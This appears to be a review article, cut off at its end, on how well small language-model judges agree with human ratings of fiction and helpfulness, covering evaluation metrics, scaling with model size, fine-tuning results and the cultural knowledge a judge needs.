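# Small judge models and subjective evaluation: creative writing, helpfulness, human calibration and ensembles

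## What a judge model does, and why subjective tasks are thought to need a large one

A judge model is a language model that grades what other language models write. It receives a request, one or more answers and usually some criteria, and it returns a score or a choice between answers. The use of judge models spread from 2023 because older automatic measures mostly counted the words an answer shared with a reference text, which is a poor measure of quality when many different answers could be good. Public leaderboards now use judge models' verdicts to rank models, and developers use them in training to reward some answers over others.

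The usual measure of a language model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. A small judge has roughly 15 billion or fewer, while large models can have several hundred billion or more. Small judges are attractive for practical reasons. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 16 judges with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. They point out that the cost of a hosted judge grows with the number of answers and the length of each prompt and verdict, and becomes a bottleneck beyond about ten thousand judgements. A hosted judge also adds delay, takes the inputs outside the user's own network, and may change without notice when the provider updates it. The cost matters a good deal in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a stand-in for human raters scores a model's answers in bulk and training pushes the model towards higher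 scores.

Small models judge well when an answer can be checked. The best one in SLMJury agreed with the answer key on almost 90% of verdicts. Small judges agree with people much less when they rate fiction or the tone of a piece of advice. One explanation is that these judgements need broad cultural knowledge and a sense of how people rate such work, and that models acquire both from large and varied pretraining, the first phase of training on general text.

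### Inputs, outputs and kinds of judge

The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) represents judging as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where J is the judge, the Cs are the candidate answers and R is the result. With one candidate, the judge works "pointwise" and usually returns a score. With two, it works "pairwise" and usually returns a choice; with more, it can return a ranking. The prompt contains the criteria. For conversations, Laddha and colleagues asked for a single rating from 1 to 5 and told the judge to consider helpfulness, accuracy, depth, creativity and how well the assistant kept track of the context. For summaries, they asked for four separate ratings. For mathematics and science, their prompts also included the correct answer, so the judge only had to compare, but a short story has no correct answer to include.

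In pairwise judging, the order of the two answers can sway the verdict. A common precaution is to judge each pair twice, once in each order, and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tested models at successive stages of training. When asked which of two scrambled texts was more creative, some judges defaulted to one answer position. The base models, which had only been pretrained, passed this check.

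Judges also differ in whether they were trained to judge. An untrained judge, which papers call "zero-shot" or "off-the-shelf", is a general model guided only by a prompt. A reward model has learned from many examples in which a person or another model preferred one answer to another. The standard kind produces only a number. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes building one by replacing a language model's final layer, which normally predicts the next word, with a layer that produces a single score. The gap between two answers' scores then determines the probability that one is preferred to the other.

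P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer an 88% chance. Training adjusts the model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. A generative reward model is also trained on preferences, but it writes out its reasoning before naming the better answer.

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested all three kinds of judge on 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese. Reward models that output only a number picked the text people preferred in 52.7% of pairs on average, and 14 untrained judges averaged 53.9%, when guessing would give 50%. The three reward models that reason first averaged about 65% across both languages. The paper's headline figure for this kind, 81.8%, is the English score of one model with 7 billion parameters.

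### Measuring agreement with people

Those percentages are pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs on which the judge picks the answer people preferred. For scores, the usual measure is correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Pearson's r measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's ρ does the same for their rank order. Neither measures whether the judge uses the same range of scores as people do. If people spread their ratings from 1 to 5 and a judge puts the answers in the same order but scores them all between 4.0 and 4.4, the correlation can still be perfect. Calibration is how closely the judge's scores, or its stated confidence, match what people say.

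Accuracy has a flaw that is easy to overlook, since a judge can collect a good deal of it by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose the preferred answer comes first in exactly half the pairs, and a judge picks the first position with probability q without reading anything. The judge is right with probability ½q + ½(1 − q), which is ½ for any q. For balanced pairs, p_e is therefore 0.5 and kappa is twice the accuracy minus one. An accuracy of 60% gives a kappa of 0.20, a fifth of the way from guessing to full agreement.

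*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) compared judges with human preferences on 2,480 pairs of stories from Reddit. The best off-the-shelf judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the human preference on 73% of pairs, and reward models trained for the task agreed on 78%. By the same arithmetic, these rates correspond to kappas of 0.46 and 0.56 on balanced pairs.

Accuracy can be misleading when most of the labels are the same. In SLMJury, a 1.5-billion-parameter model rated conversations that much larger models had also rated. When Laddha and colleagues divided the ratings into good (4 or more) and the rest, the small model agreed with the larger ones 70% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.016 and its rank correlation 0.018. It gave most conversations much the same score, and that score usually fell in the same category as the larger models' ratings.

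Kappa also has a weighted form for rating scales, which penalizes a three-point disagreement more than a one-point disagreement. Weighted values often look high, and they cannot be compared directly with the kappas above.

### Checkable and subjective tasks

A task is checkable if a calculation, an answer key or a reliable source can settle which answer is better. Few of a story's qualities can be checked this way. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives creativity, pace and plot as examples of qualities that are hard to verify. On a checkable task, the judge is a cheap substitute for a human marker, but creative writing has no mark scheme, so the verdict depends on whose taste the judge applies.

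*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters when the answers, judges and people stay the same. Three people and five large judge models rated 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. On whether an answer met the verifiable demands of the task, a judge's ratings correlated with a person's at 0.42, close to the 0.47 between two people. On whether the language was acceptable, the correlation was 0.21 between a judge and a person and 0.36 between two people. The human figure is a useful baseline because people also agree less on subjective qualities, so part of any judge's shortfall is disagreement that no judge could remove. The line between verifiable and subjective qualities is not always clear. The paper classes hallucination (invented content) as subjective, although a patient fact-checker could settle many such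 cases.

Helpfulness depends partly on facts that can be checked and partly on judgment. One request in the collection used by Mukherjee and colleagues comes from a woman whose first child was born by Caesarean section six years earlier. Her family is pressing for a second, she hopes for a normal delivery, and she asks what difficulties to expect and what precautions to take. A doctor can check whether an answer has the risks right, including the risk that the womb will rupture. It is a matter of judgment how long the answer should be, and whether it should open with that risk or first tell her that many such births go well under proper care and then put the dangers in proportion. Two answers could contain the same true statements, and only one of them would frighten her. Mukherjee and colleagues report that in this and similar cases, which they picked by hand as illustrations, the judge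 models scored for medical completeness while people gave weight to reassurance, cost and access to care.

Datasets of human ratings show the same division. *HelpSteer* (2023) collected separate ratings for correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity and overall helpfulness. In its successor, *HelpSteer2* (2024), agreement between annotators (weighted kappa) reached 0.79 for both correctness and helpfulness but only 0.55 for verbosity, as one would expect if length is largely a matter of preference. *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026) divides ratings of creative work in a similar way. It rates whether a model did what the prompt asked, the least subjective of its scales, separately from usability and taste.

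High agreement in such datasets can partly reflect how the data was filtered, however. For HelpSteer3, Wang, Zeng and colleagues kept the three most similar ratings of each pair, then dropped any pair on which even those three were far apart, partly because they considered such tasks "overly subjective". The weighted kappa of 0.89 measures agreement only on the ratings that remained. Training or testing a judge on such data exposes it to fewer disputed cases than real users would present.

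### The argument for size

The case that subjective tasks need a large judge, with its proposed remedies, runs as follows.

1. Subjective judgement draws on broad cultural knowledge.
2. It also needs calibration to how people rate.
3. Knowledge and calibration both grow with the scale and diversity of pretraining.
4. Small judges therefore fall short on subjective tasks.
5. Human ratings, or an ensemble of several judges, can make up the difference.

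SLMJury does not contain the argument that subjective tasks need a large judge, either in its discussion or in its limitations. Laddha and colleagues put creative writing outside their scope and warn that their findings may not carry over to subjective evaluation. On the checkable tasks they studied, they attribute most of the spread between judges to how many domains a model covers well, and explicitly not to its parameter count. The argument is better read as several separate claims, any of which could be wrong even if the others are right. In their survey, for instance, Li and colleagues credit the strength of language-model judges to prior knowledge from vast training corpora, and separately present groups of judges as a remedy for the biases of a single one.

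In the examples in Mukherjee and colleagues, judges and people agreed closely on answers about why a woman's parents pay for her first childbirth in Telugu tradition, and about how the Kannada of North Karnataka differs from that of Bengaluru. If the judges lacked cultural knowledge, they should have disagreed with people most on questions like these. Answers about customs that a whole community knows can be judged like factual answers. Judges and people disagreed more over what a worried or poor family would want from an answer, which may be cultural knowledge in a wider sense but can't be tested with a quiz. All five judges on the questions about custom were large, so a small one might still get the customs wrong.

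The claim about calibration would be weaker if a judge matched the range of human scores but still ranked the answers in the wrong order. Something close to this happened when Mukherjee and colleagues trained three judges of 24 to 32 billion parameters on human labels for health advice. The spread of the judges' scores rose from about a third of the human spread to slightly above it, but their correlation with human scores rose only from 0.08 to 0.13.

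If larger models in the same family were no better at judging subjective tasks, that would count against the role of scale. Wang and colleagues trained WorldPM reward models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs of forum answers, ranked by users' votes. Larger models did better on tests with definite answers, but subjective tests showed no clear trend. The two larger models performed about equally on the subjective tests until the researchers corrected for length and formatting, after which the largest did better on most of them. This gives some support for scale and suggests that crude preferences for long answers can hide its effect. *Beyond Correctness* also reports no consistent gain from 8 to 27 billion parameters, but a probable copying error weakens that evidence. The English scores in its table for the 27-billion model match those of an unrelated 7-billion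 model in seven of eight genres.

Large models have usually also been trained on more diverse text, so the effect of diversity has to be tested separately from that of size. In a side experiment for WorldPM, a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on votes from a mathematics forum predicted the preferences of chatbot users as well as one trained on votes from the whole network of forums (62.9% against 62.8%). Both models had the same pretraining, so the experiment tested the diversity of the preference data but not that of the pretraining data.

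Evidence that a small judge does as well as a large one on the same pairs, or that large judges also fail, would undermine the conclusion that small judges fall short because they are small. The 7-billion-parameter reward model in *Beyond Correctness* comes close to providing the first kind of evidence. It scored 81.8% in English, compared with 68.7% for the best untrained judge, but it had training that the untrained judges lacked. *CLIN* (2026), a study of short Persian literary texts, provides the second kind. It found that none of seven models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, satisfactorily tracked human ratings of emotion or attractiveness.

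A rival hypothesis is that judging takes much less capacity than writing. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, argue that small models judge badly when prompted because they express their assessments badly. The researchers took models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and trained simple classifiers on their internal activations, the numbers a model computes while it reads. The classifiers came much closer to a large judge's scores than the models' written verdicts did. But the texts were solutions to mathematics and science problems, and the target was another model's scores, so the experiment did not test whether a small model's activations also hold a usable signal about which story people would enjoy.

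To be useful, a correction based on human ratings has to improve agreement on answers whose ratings were not used to make it, and an ensemble has to beat the best single judge available. Ensembles are limited because averaging removes only the errors that judges do not share. When Mukherjee and colleagues averaged their five judges, the average moved closer to human opinion, but on the subjective qualities it was still further from the other human raters than a single person was.

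## How agreement with people changes with the size of the judge

If subjective judgement needs a large model, larger judges should agree with people more, and the gain should be greater on subjective tasks than on tasks with an answer key. An equal gain on both would only mean that larger models are better at most things, so the comparison has to start with the tasks that have an answer key.

### Judging with the answer in the prompt

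For SLMJury, Laddha and colleagues had two models, one with 32 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, solve problems from eight collections. Three cover mathematics, two cover school science, and three cover general reasoning, with tasks such as identifying the most plausible next sentence or the person a pronoun refers to. A program checked each final answer against the key and labelled the solution correct or incorrect. The 16 judges then had to reproduce that label with the correct answer in their prompts. The task was not subjective, because every problem, including the next-sentence ones, has one keyed answer and no person rated the solutions.

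Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, agreed with the key on 89.55% of 64,824 verdicts, and Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion, agreed on 88.22%. In the Qwen3 family, one-word verdicts were right 67.9% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters, 84.1% at 1.7 billion, 87.6% at 4 billion and 89.5% at 14 billion. Almost all of the improvement came between 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters.

Some of this agreement is easy to reach. The two models being judged solved 95.5% and 82.5% of the problems in GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic, so a judge that approved every solution would have matched about 89% of the labels there. Phi-4 matched 98.5%. Errors in the labels may also limit agreement. On the next-sentence task, six judges of 4 to 14 billion parameters all scored between 79.2% and 79.7% when they reasoned first. Each had the correct answer in its prompt, so errors in the labels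 would explain this narrow range better than a shared lack of common sense.

The gap between agreement on mathematics and on general reasoning ranged from under 10 points in some model families to nearly 40 in others, and model size does not explain the variation. Qwen2.5-7B agreed with the key on 95.9% of mathematical verdicts and 58.7% of general ones, while Qwen3-1.7B, a quarter of its size, had a gap of only about 8 points. Letting Qwen2.5-7B reason at length before answering raised its general score to 80.5% and removed much of its gap.

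The judges ranked in a different order on a task without an answer key. Laddha and colleagues had them rate 80 conversations and compared the ratings with those of two much larger models. Phi-4 fell to ninth place, with a rank correlation of 0.21, while Phi-4-Reasoning, a version with extra training in reasoning, came first with 0.57. Both have 14 billion parameters. Within the Qwen3 family, the correlation did rise with size, from about zero at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.43 at 4 billion and 0.55 at 14 billion, a larger increase than on the tasks with an answer key. However, this increase was measured on only 80 conversations, and one of the two reference models was also a Qwen, so the larger Qwen3 judges may have agreed with it partly because related models rate in similar ways.

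### Short stories

The labels in LitBench come from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users answer a prompt with a short story and other users vote on the stories. Fein and colleagues treated the story with more upvotes as the better one and tried to remove other reasons for its lead. They dropped very short stories, very long ones, and those with fewer than 10 upvotes. They kept a pair of stories only if the vote counts differed by at least 25% and the winner was posted later, so that it had not had more time to collect votes. The longer story still won 65% of the remaining pairs, so they discarded pairs until longer and shorter winners were balanced. The final set has 2,480 pairs, with stories averaging 550 words. All the stories date from after 2 January 2023, which makes it less likely that the judges' pretraining data included them.

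Each untrained judge had to explain its choice before making it, and its score is an average over both orders of each pair. Fein and colleagues also picked the best of several prompts for each model family. Some of those prompts asked directly which story would get more upvotes on Reddit, so the judges had a fair chance to predict Reddit readers' preferences.

Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters chose the story people preferred in 58.1% of pairs, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion in 59.9% and Gemma 3 with 12 billion in 65.7%. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion, reached 70.0%. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose sizes are unpublished, scored 70.2% and 73.1%. The difference between the weakest small judge and the best large one is 15 points.

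These results seem to strongly support the argument from size, although agreement rises unevenly. Gemma 3 beat GPT-4.1-mini (63.0%) and came within five points of a model more than 50 times its size. It is also newer than the Llama and Qwen judges, so its lead over them may come as much from newer training as from a few billion more parameters. Fein and colleagues write that untrained judges improve meaningfully with size, but also that their performance "scales unpredictably".

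Fein and colleagues described the difference between two stories with 32 features, such as a protagonist's self-reflection or dark humour in the dialogue, and fitted a linear model to them. It chose the preferred story in 61.2% of held-out pairs. The untrained 7- and 8-billion-parameter judges, which had the two lowest scores, did slightly worse than this much simpler model.

### Helpfulness and chat preferences

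Helpfulness has been tested with a wider range of judges. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) compared 21 untrained judges, ranging from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, on the same 11,765 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets. The five judges below 10 billion parameters agreed with the datasets' labels on 59.3% of pairs on average. The nine between 10 and 100 billion averaged 68.3%, the five between 100 billion and a trillion averaged 68.0%, and the two above a trillion averaged 71.3%. Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, scored 71.6%, a point below Kimi-K3, which has 2.8 trillion.

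These averages mix datasets labeled by which answer people liked with datasets labeled by which answer was correct, and none is devoted to creative writing. Results for single datasets allow a cleaner comparison. The table shows judges from one family, Qwen3.5, plus Kimi-K3 as the largest judge. The correctness column is the mean of two benchmarks, JudgeBench and PPE Best-of-K, which include comparisons that depend on whether an answer is right. The next column uses HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings. The chat arena column is the mean of three datasets from a public site where users vote between two models' answers. SHP uses Reddit votes on replies to users' questions.

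| Untrained judge | Correctness | HelpSteer2 | Chat arenas | SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion | 49.1% | 47.8% | 48.3% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | 55.0% | 62.0% | 51.9% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 74.1% | 72.4% | 62.2% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 77.1% | 72.8% | 62.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 81.3% | 76.4% | 65.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion | 82.5% | 74.7% | 63.4% | 58.3% |
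| Qwen3.5, 397 billion | 80.8% | 73.1% | 63.9% | 58.8% |
| Kimi-K3, 2.8 trillion | 87.2% | 76.0% | 64.2% | 59.6% |

Agreement with people on helpfulness rises sharply as judges grow to 4 billion parameters, and only slightly after that. The smallest judge does no better than chance, while the 4-billion-parameter judge agrees with the HelpSteer2 annotators on 72% of pairs. Kimi-K3 has 700 times as many parameters as the 4-billion-parameter judge but gains less than 4 points on HelpSteer2 and 2 points on the chat arenas. Its gain on correctness is larger, at 13 points.

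Most questions in RewardBench 2 have checkable answers, so its scores are best kept apart from these figures, although developers often quote it as a general test of judges. On the pairs that Cao and colleagues drew from it, the 4-billion-parameter judge scored 89.6% and Kimi-K3 scored 94.4%. A small judge can score highly on RewardBench 2 and still disagree with more than a third of the votes in a chat arena.

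Each figure in the table rests on a few hundred to a few thousand pairs, so gaps of two or three points between neighbouring rows may be due to chance. Cao and colleagues also used the 27-billion judge to screen the pairs, which could have favoured comparisons that this model handles consistently. The two largest Qwen judges are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each word (about 10 of the 122 billion and 17 of the 397 billion). By that measure they are smaller than the 27-billion judge, which uses all of its parameters, so the flat stretch in the middle of the table is weaker evidence about the effect of scale than it appears. Kimi-K3's result is harder to dismiss, because its gain on correctness shows that it is a stronger judge, yet it hardly gains on the arenas.

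A judge can also score low because it fails to give a clear choice. Cao and colleagues counted a verdict as wrong if they could not extract a choice from it. On people's preferences between summaries, the 4-billion-parameter judge scored 33.7%, far below guessing. Missing verdicts or declared ties are a likelier cause than a difference in taste from the annotators, which would hardly produce a score that low.

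The two smallest judges failed at a more basic level, choosing mostly by position. When Cao and colleagues asked them which of two answers had more of some quality, such as clarity or warmth, they chose the second answer about 80% of the time, whichever order the answers came in. Only 16.5% of the 0.8-billion-parameter judge's comparisons and 10.6% of the 2-billion-parameter judge's gave the same result in both orders, compared with between 27% and 64% for the other 19 judges. Choices based mostly on position can't show whether a judge agrees with people about the answers, so the steep first part of the curve measures the ability to do the task at all.

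Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found a similar pattern in an older model family. They ran Qwen3 judges of 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters on 1,997 votes from Chatbot Arena, and agreement rose from 62.5% for the smallest to 68.8% for the largest. Only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion remained statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. On PandaLM, another set of pairwise preferences, agreement was 77.9% for the smallest judge and 76.9% for the largest.

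### Whether the climb is steeper on subjective tasks

Yang and colleagues also tested their judges on LLMBar, a set of 419 adversarial pairs in which the worse answer often has superficial appeal. Increasing the judge's size from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters raised its score by 21 points on LLMBar, compared with 6 on the arena votes. The WorldPM models of Wang and colleagues also improved with size on adversarial tests, but not on subjective ones. However, Yang and colleagues saw no gain from size on a set of 200 graded answers to technical questions.

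Differences in percentage points could understate the effect of size on helpfulness, because disagreement among people limits every judge's score. If no judge could exceed 70% on arena votes, scores would rise little with size, however much size mattered. One way to allow for this limit is to measure a small judge's lead over guessing as a share of the best judge's lead. On correctness, Kimi-K3 beats guessing by 37 points, and the 9-billion-parameter judge has 73% of that lead. On HelpSteer2, the chat arenas and SHP, the same small judge has between 88% and 90% of Kimi-K3's lead. By this measure, scores still rise less with size for helpfulness than for correctness, at least when the checkable questions are hard. When those questions are easier, as in RewardBench 2, small judges are close to the best on both kinds of task.

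By the same measure, agreement appears to rise more steeply with size on fiction than on any of the helpfulness datasets, although the fiction judges also differ in company and generation. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter judges in LitBench have only 43% and 35% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lead over guessing, and the 12-billion Gemma 3 has 68%. Generation matters a great deal. In Cao and colleagues' results, Qwen3.5-9B, from 2026, was within a point of Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model from 2025 (66.7% against 67.5%), and the 31-billion Gemma 4 beat the 27-billion Gemma 3 by more than 4 points.

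The small and large judges compared in LitBench are also out of date. Its Llama and Qwen judges date from 2024, and OpenAI and Anthropic have released several stronger generations of models since GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A current large model may agree with Reddit's voters more than 73% of the time, and small models may have improved even more. Cao and colleagues used judges from 2026, but only open-weight models.

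There is one clear case of size helping on a question without right answers. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 75 model configurations, from 0.27 billion to a trillion parameters, with human preferences in moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. If D is the distance between a model's preferences and people's, and S is the number of parameters, the fitted curve is

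D ∝ S^−0.10

On this curve, a model ten times as large is about 21% closer to people, and halving the distance takes roughly a thousandfold increase in size. The curve accounts for half of the variation between models. Small models differ widely, and some are closer to people than their size would predict. The models are compared with a pattern across many people, which is steadier than one user's vote in a chat arena. This may be why the effect of size is easier to see here.

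For untrained judges, agreement with people rises steeply with size up to about 4 billion parameters, moderately up to about 30 billion, and only slightly beyond that. The argument that size matters applies better to fiction than to helpfulness. Even for fiction, the evidence lacks a test of a single family of current models, from small to large, on the same pairs of stories.

### How training changes the effect of size

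The LitBench reward models that reached 78% were small. Fein and colleagues trained them on 43,827 further pairs of stories from the same forum, nearly all from 2014 to 2022. The best was a Llama with 8 billion parameters that outputs only a score. A Llama of that size without this training reached 58%. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge that names the better story without giving an explanation did almost as well as the best model. Versions of this second kind of judge with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters reached similar accuracy after training. This suggests that judging these stories doesn't require knowledge that only large models hold, since training on about 44,000 pairs was enough to put a small model ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

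The quality of the training pairs mattered more than their number. Fein and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model on much larger collections with fewer filters. Accuracy levelled off at 65% when they dropped the rule that the winner must be the later story. It levelled off at 70% when they kept that rule but didn't balance lengths, and the model strongly preferred the longer story.

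Written reasoning made the trained judges less accurate. When Fein and colleagues taught them to write explanations copied from GPT-4.1 before the verdict, accuracy fell to 72%. These judges still improved with size, but they started lower and reached 74% at best. But reasoning helped on questions that were mostly checkable. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues let Qwen3 judges with no further training think before answering. On reasoning problems, the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter judge rose from 77% to 96%. The 1.7-billion-parameter judge rose from 66% to 87%, above the larger judge's score without thinking. The two experiments differ in more than subject, since the story judges imitated another model's explanations and the Qwen3 judges used a skill from their own training. Still, extra reasoning can make up for smaller size on problems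 that have an answer, and no similar result has appeared for stories.

Larger judges still do better on checkable tasks after training. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), the scores of trained Qwen2.5 judges rose steadily on four general benchmarks as size increased from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), a trained judge with 0.8 billion parameters stayed near chance on benchmarks of this kind. Going from 4 to 9 billion added at most 3 points, so the gains level off at about the same size as for untrained judges. It is apparently easier for a very small model to learn one forum's taste in stories than to learn to spot a wrong answer.

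Cao and colleagues fine-tuned judges of several sizes and compared them across all 17 of their datasets. Fine-tuning on about 35,000 labelled pairs raised the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 judge's agreement with people from 63.8% to 72.9%, level with Kimi-K3 without fine-tuning. The 27-billion-parameter judge rose from 70.8% to 75.7%, so its advantage over the smaller judge shrank from 7.0 points to 2.7.

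They also tried a lighter method, which leaves the model as it is. The judge compares two answers on 87 qualities, one at a time and in both orders. Each comparison d is +1 if answer A has more of the quality, −1 if B has more, and 0 if the judge gives no consistent verdict. A formula then combines them:

P(A is preferred) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Here σ is the logistic function, which also turns a reward model's scores into a probability, and b is a constant. The weights w are learned from each dataset's labels, so verbosity gets a negative weight if the annotators liked brevity. The idea is that judges often identify the same qualities but disagree about which ones matter. Even when two judges picked different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the individual qualities for which both gave a consistent verdict. The 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the others about as often as much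 larger judges did, although fewer of its verdicts were consistent.

Averaged over judges and datasets, this reweighting raised accuracy from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. With only 256 labelled pairs per dataset, it beat fine-tuning on all four judges for which Cao and colleagues tried both. One benchmark, RM-Bench, inflates this average. The plainer answer almost always wins in its pairs, and learning to prefer that answer raised accuracy there from 65% to 94%. Without RM-Bench, the average gain is 4.0 points. The gain was 8.8 points on the Reddit votes in SHP but only 0.1 on HelpSteer2, where the 4-billion-parameter judge fell from 72.4% to 69.1%. On the three chat arena datasets, the average gains were between 0.6 and 3.4 points. Better weights therefore did little to improve judgments of helpfulness, for small judges or large ones.

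Full training may help more. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained judges of 4 and 12 billion parameters on a mixture that included LitBench and the written human critiques in HelpSteer3. Both sizes improved on all seven benchmarks, including the test pairs from LitBench and HelpSteer3.

What a trained judge learns may not carry over to other readers, though. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 new stories for each of 40 prompts, and their 8-billion-parameter reward model picked the best and the worst. Crowd workers who read both preferred the one it ranked best 56.4% of the time, a small margin for the top and bottom of 64 stories. On five other benchmarks of writing quality, which mostly use edited drafts and text by language models, the same reward model scored 66.8% on one and between 47% and 54% on the rest, no better than an untrained judge a tenth of its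 size would. Its 78% score measures agreement with r/WritingPrompts voters about stories by people.

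## Cultural knowledge: what a reader must know to judge, and how much a small model holds

The LitBench reward model may have failed on most other tests of writing quality because the readers whose judgments they are based on used knowledge that it lacks. The argument for larger judges similarly assumes that judging requires broad cultural knowledge that a small model can't hold. There is good evidence that small models hold fewer rare facts, but much less evidence that a judge needs them.

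### What a reader brings to a text

Readers need to know earlier versions of a stock plot to recognise it and the original of a parody to understand it, and many jokes work only if readers have the expectation that the punchline breaks. Readers also need to know how people live and speak. *JuICE* (2026) collects errors about such things from stories, ideas and advice that language models wrote for four countries. One text set in Indonesia presents the scent of jasmine as a sign of peace, although Indonesian readers associate it with funerals and spirits. Another, for Korean students, uses the phrase "Nailed It!", which is correct English but the wrong register for readers who would expect an encouragement from Korean exam culture. A third tells travellers that Indonesia requires modest dress only at religious sites, when people generally expect it in markets and malls too.

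A judge could look up the last of these, since travel guides explain dress codes. It would have more trouble with a story that sends a Bangladeshi character to a coffee shop where any local reader would expect a roadside tea stall. People seldom write such things down because everyone around them already knows them. Language models learn mostly from written text, so knowledge that everyone in a community shares can still be rare in their training data.

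### Why originality depends on memory

Suppose two survivors of a wrecked spaceship reach an empty green planet, and the last line reveals that their names are Adam and Eve. Science-fiction writers have used this ending so often that editors treat it as a cliché. A judge that has absorbed many such stories might give the ending a probability of 1 in 4 before reading it, while a judge that has met none might give it 1 in 1,000. Information theory measures surprise in bits:

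surprise = −log₂ p

The same ending carries 2 bits of surprise for the well-read judge and about 10 for the other, so only the second judge has reason to call the twist original.

*CLIN* turns this idea into a formula for short Persian texts. It multiplies a text's average per-word surprise, measured with a language model, by the text's distance from others on the same topic. The result correlates at 0.45 with people's ratings of originality, about as well as the best judge models do. The paper also uses creativity researcher Margaret Boden's distinction between novelty relative to everything a culture has produced and novelty relative to one person's or system's own past work. A judge model can compare a text only with what is in its memory, so its ability to measure the first kind of novelty is limited by how much of the culture that memory covers.

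Holding more cultural knowledge doesn't always bring a judge's ratings closer to people's, though. Readers who have never met the Adam and Eve ending may enjoy it, and a judge that doesn't recognize it would then agree with them better than one that does. To match its readers, a judge needs to recognize roughly what they recognize. Clichés should be among the easiest patterns for a small model to learn, because they are common in text. A small judge is more likely to miss patterns that its readers know well but that seldom appear in its training data.

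### How much a model can store

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models can store by training them on random strings. Random strings contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. As the researchers added strings, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of each parameter raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

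Other methods give different figures. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimated 2 bits per parameter, using artificial facts that the model had to reproduce. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits using random labels. The table converts all three figures into total storage.

| Bits per parameter | 1 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 0.45 GB | 31.5 GB |
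| 2 | 0.25 GB | 17.5 GB |
| 0.8 | 0.1 GB | 7 GB |

These totals are rough because Morris and colleagues tabulate capacities only for models with fewer than 7 million parameters, and 70 billion is a long extrapolation. A model must also use the same capacity for grammar, reasoning and everything else it learns. The larger model has 70 times the capacity of the smaller one, whichever constant is right.

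*Physics of Language Models* estimates that a 7-billion-parameter model, at 2 bits per parameter, could hold more than the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. By that estimate, many small judges have room for an encyclopedia's worth of cultural knowledge, but they don't hold it because training fills the space with other information.

### Which facts a small model loses

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, compare training to packing a knapsack. Training lowers a model's average error in predicting text, so limited capacity goes first to whatever lowers that error most. Common words and patterns come up constantly and repay the space they take. A fact earns its place only if it comes up often enough, and the required frequency falls as the model grows:

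f_threshold ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

Here M is the model's capacity, and α describes how quickly error on ordinary web text falls as models get larger. To test the formula, Gu and colleagues mixed fictional biographies into web text at different frequencies and trained models of several sizes on the mixture. The formula predicted an exponent of 1.28, and they measured 1.15. With the measured exponent, a model 70 times as large can learn facts that are about 130 times as rare.

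Below the threshold, repetition hardly helps. When biographies made up 20% of the training mix, a 70-million-parameter model recalled almost none of them, even after training on each one about 3,000 times. A 410-million-parameter model, tested on a larger set of biographies, recalled almost none of them when they made up 30% of the mix, but about 80% of them at 40%. These experiments are the best causal evidence that model size limits knowledge of rare facts, because the researchers controlled both model size and how often the facts appeared.

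Released models show the same pattern more gradually. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to list scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real and relevant. They fitted this curve to the results of 16 models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

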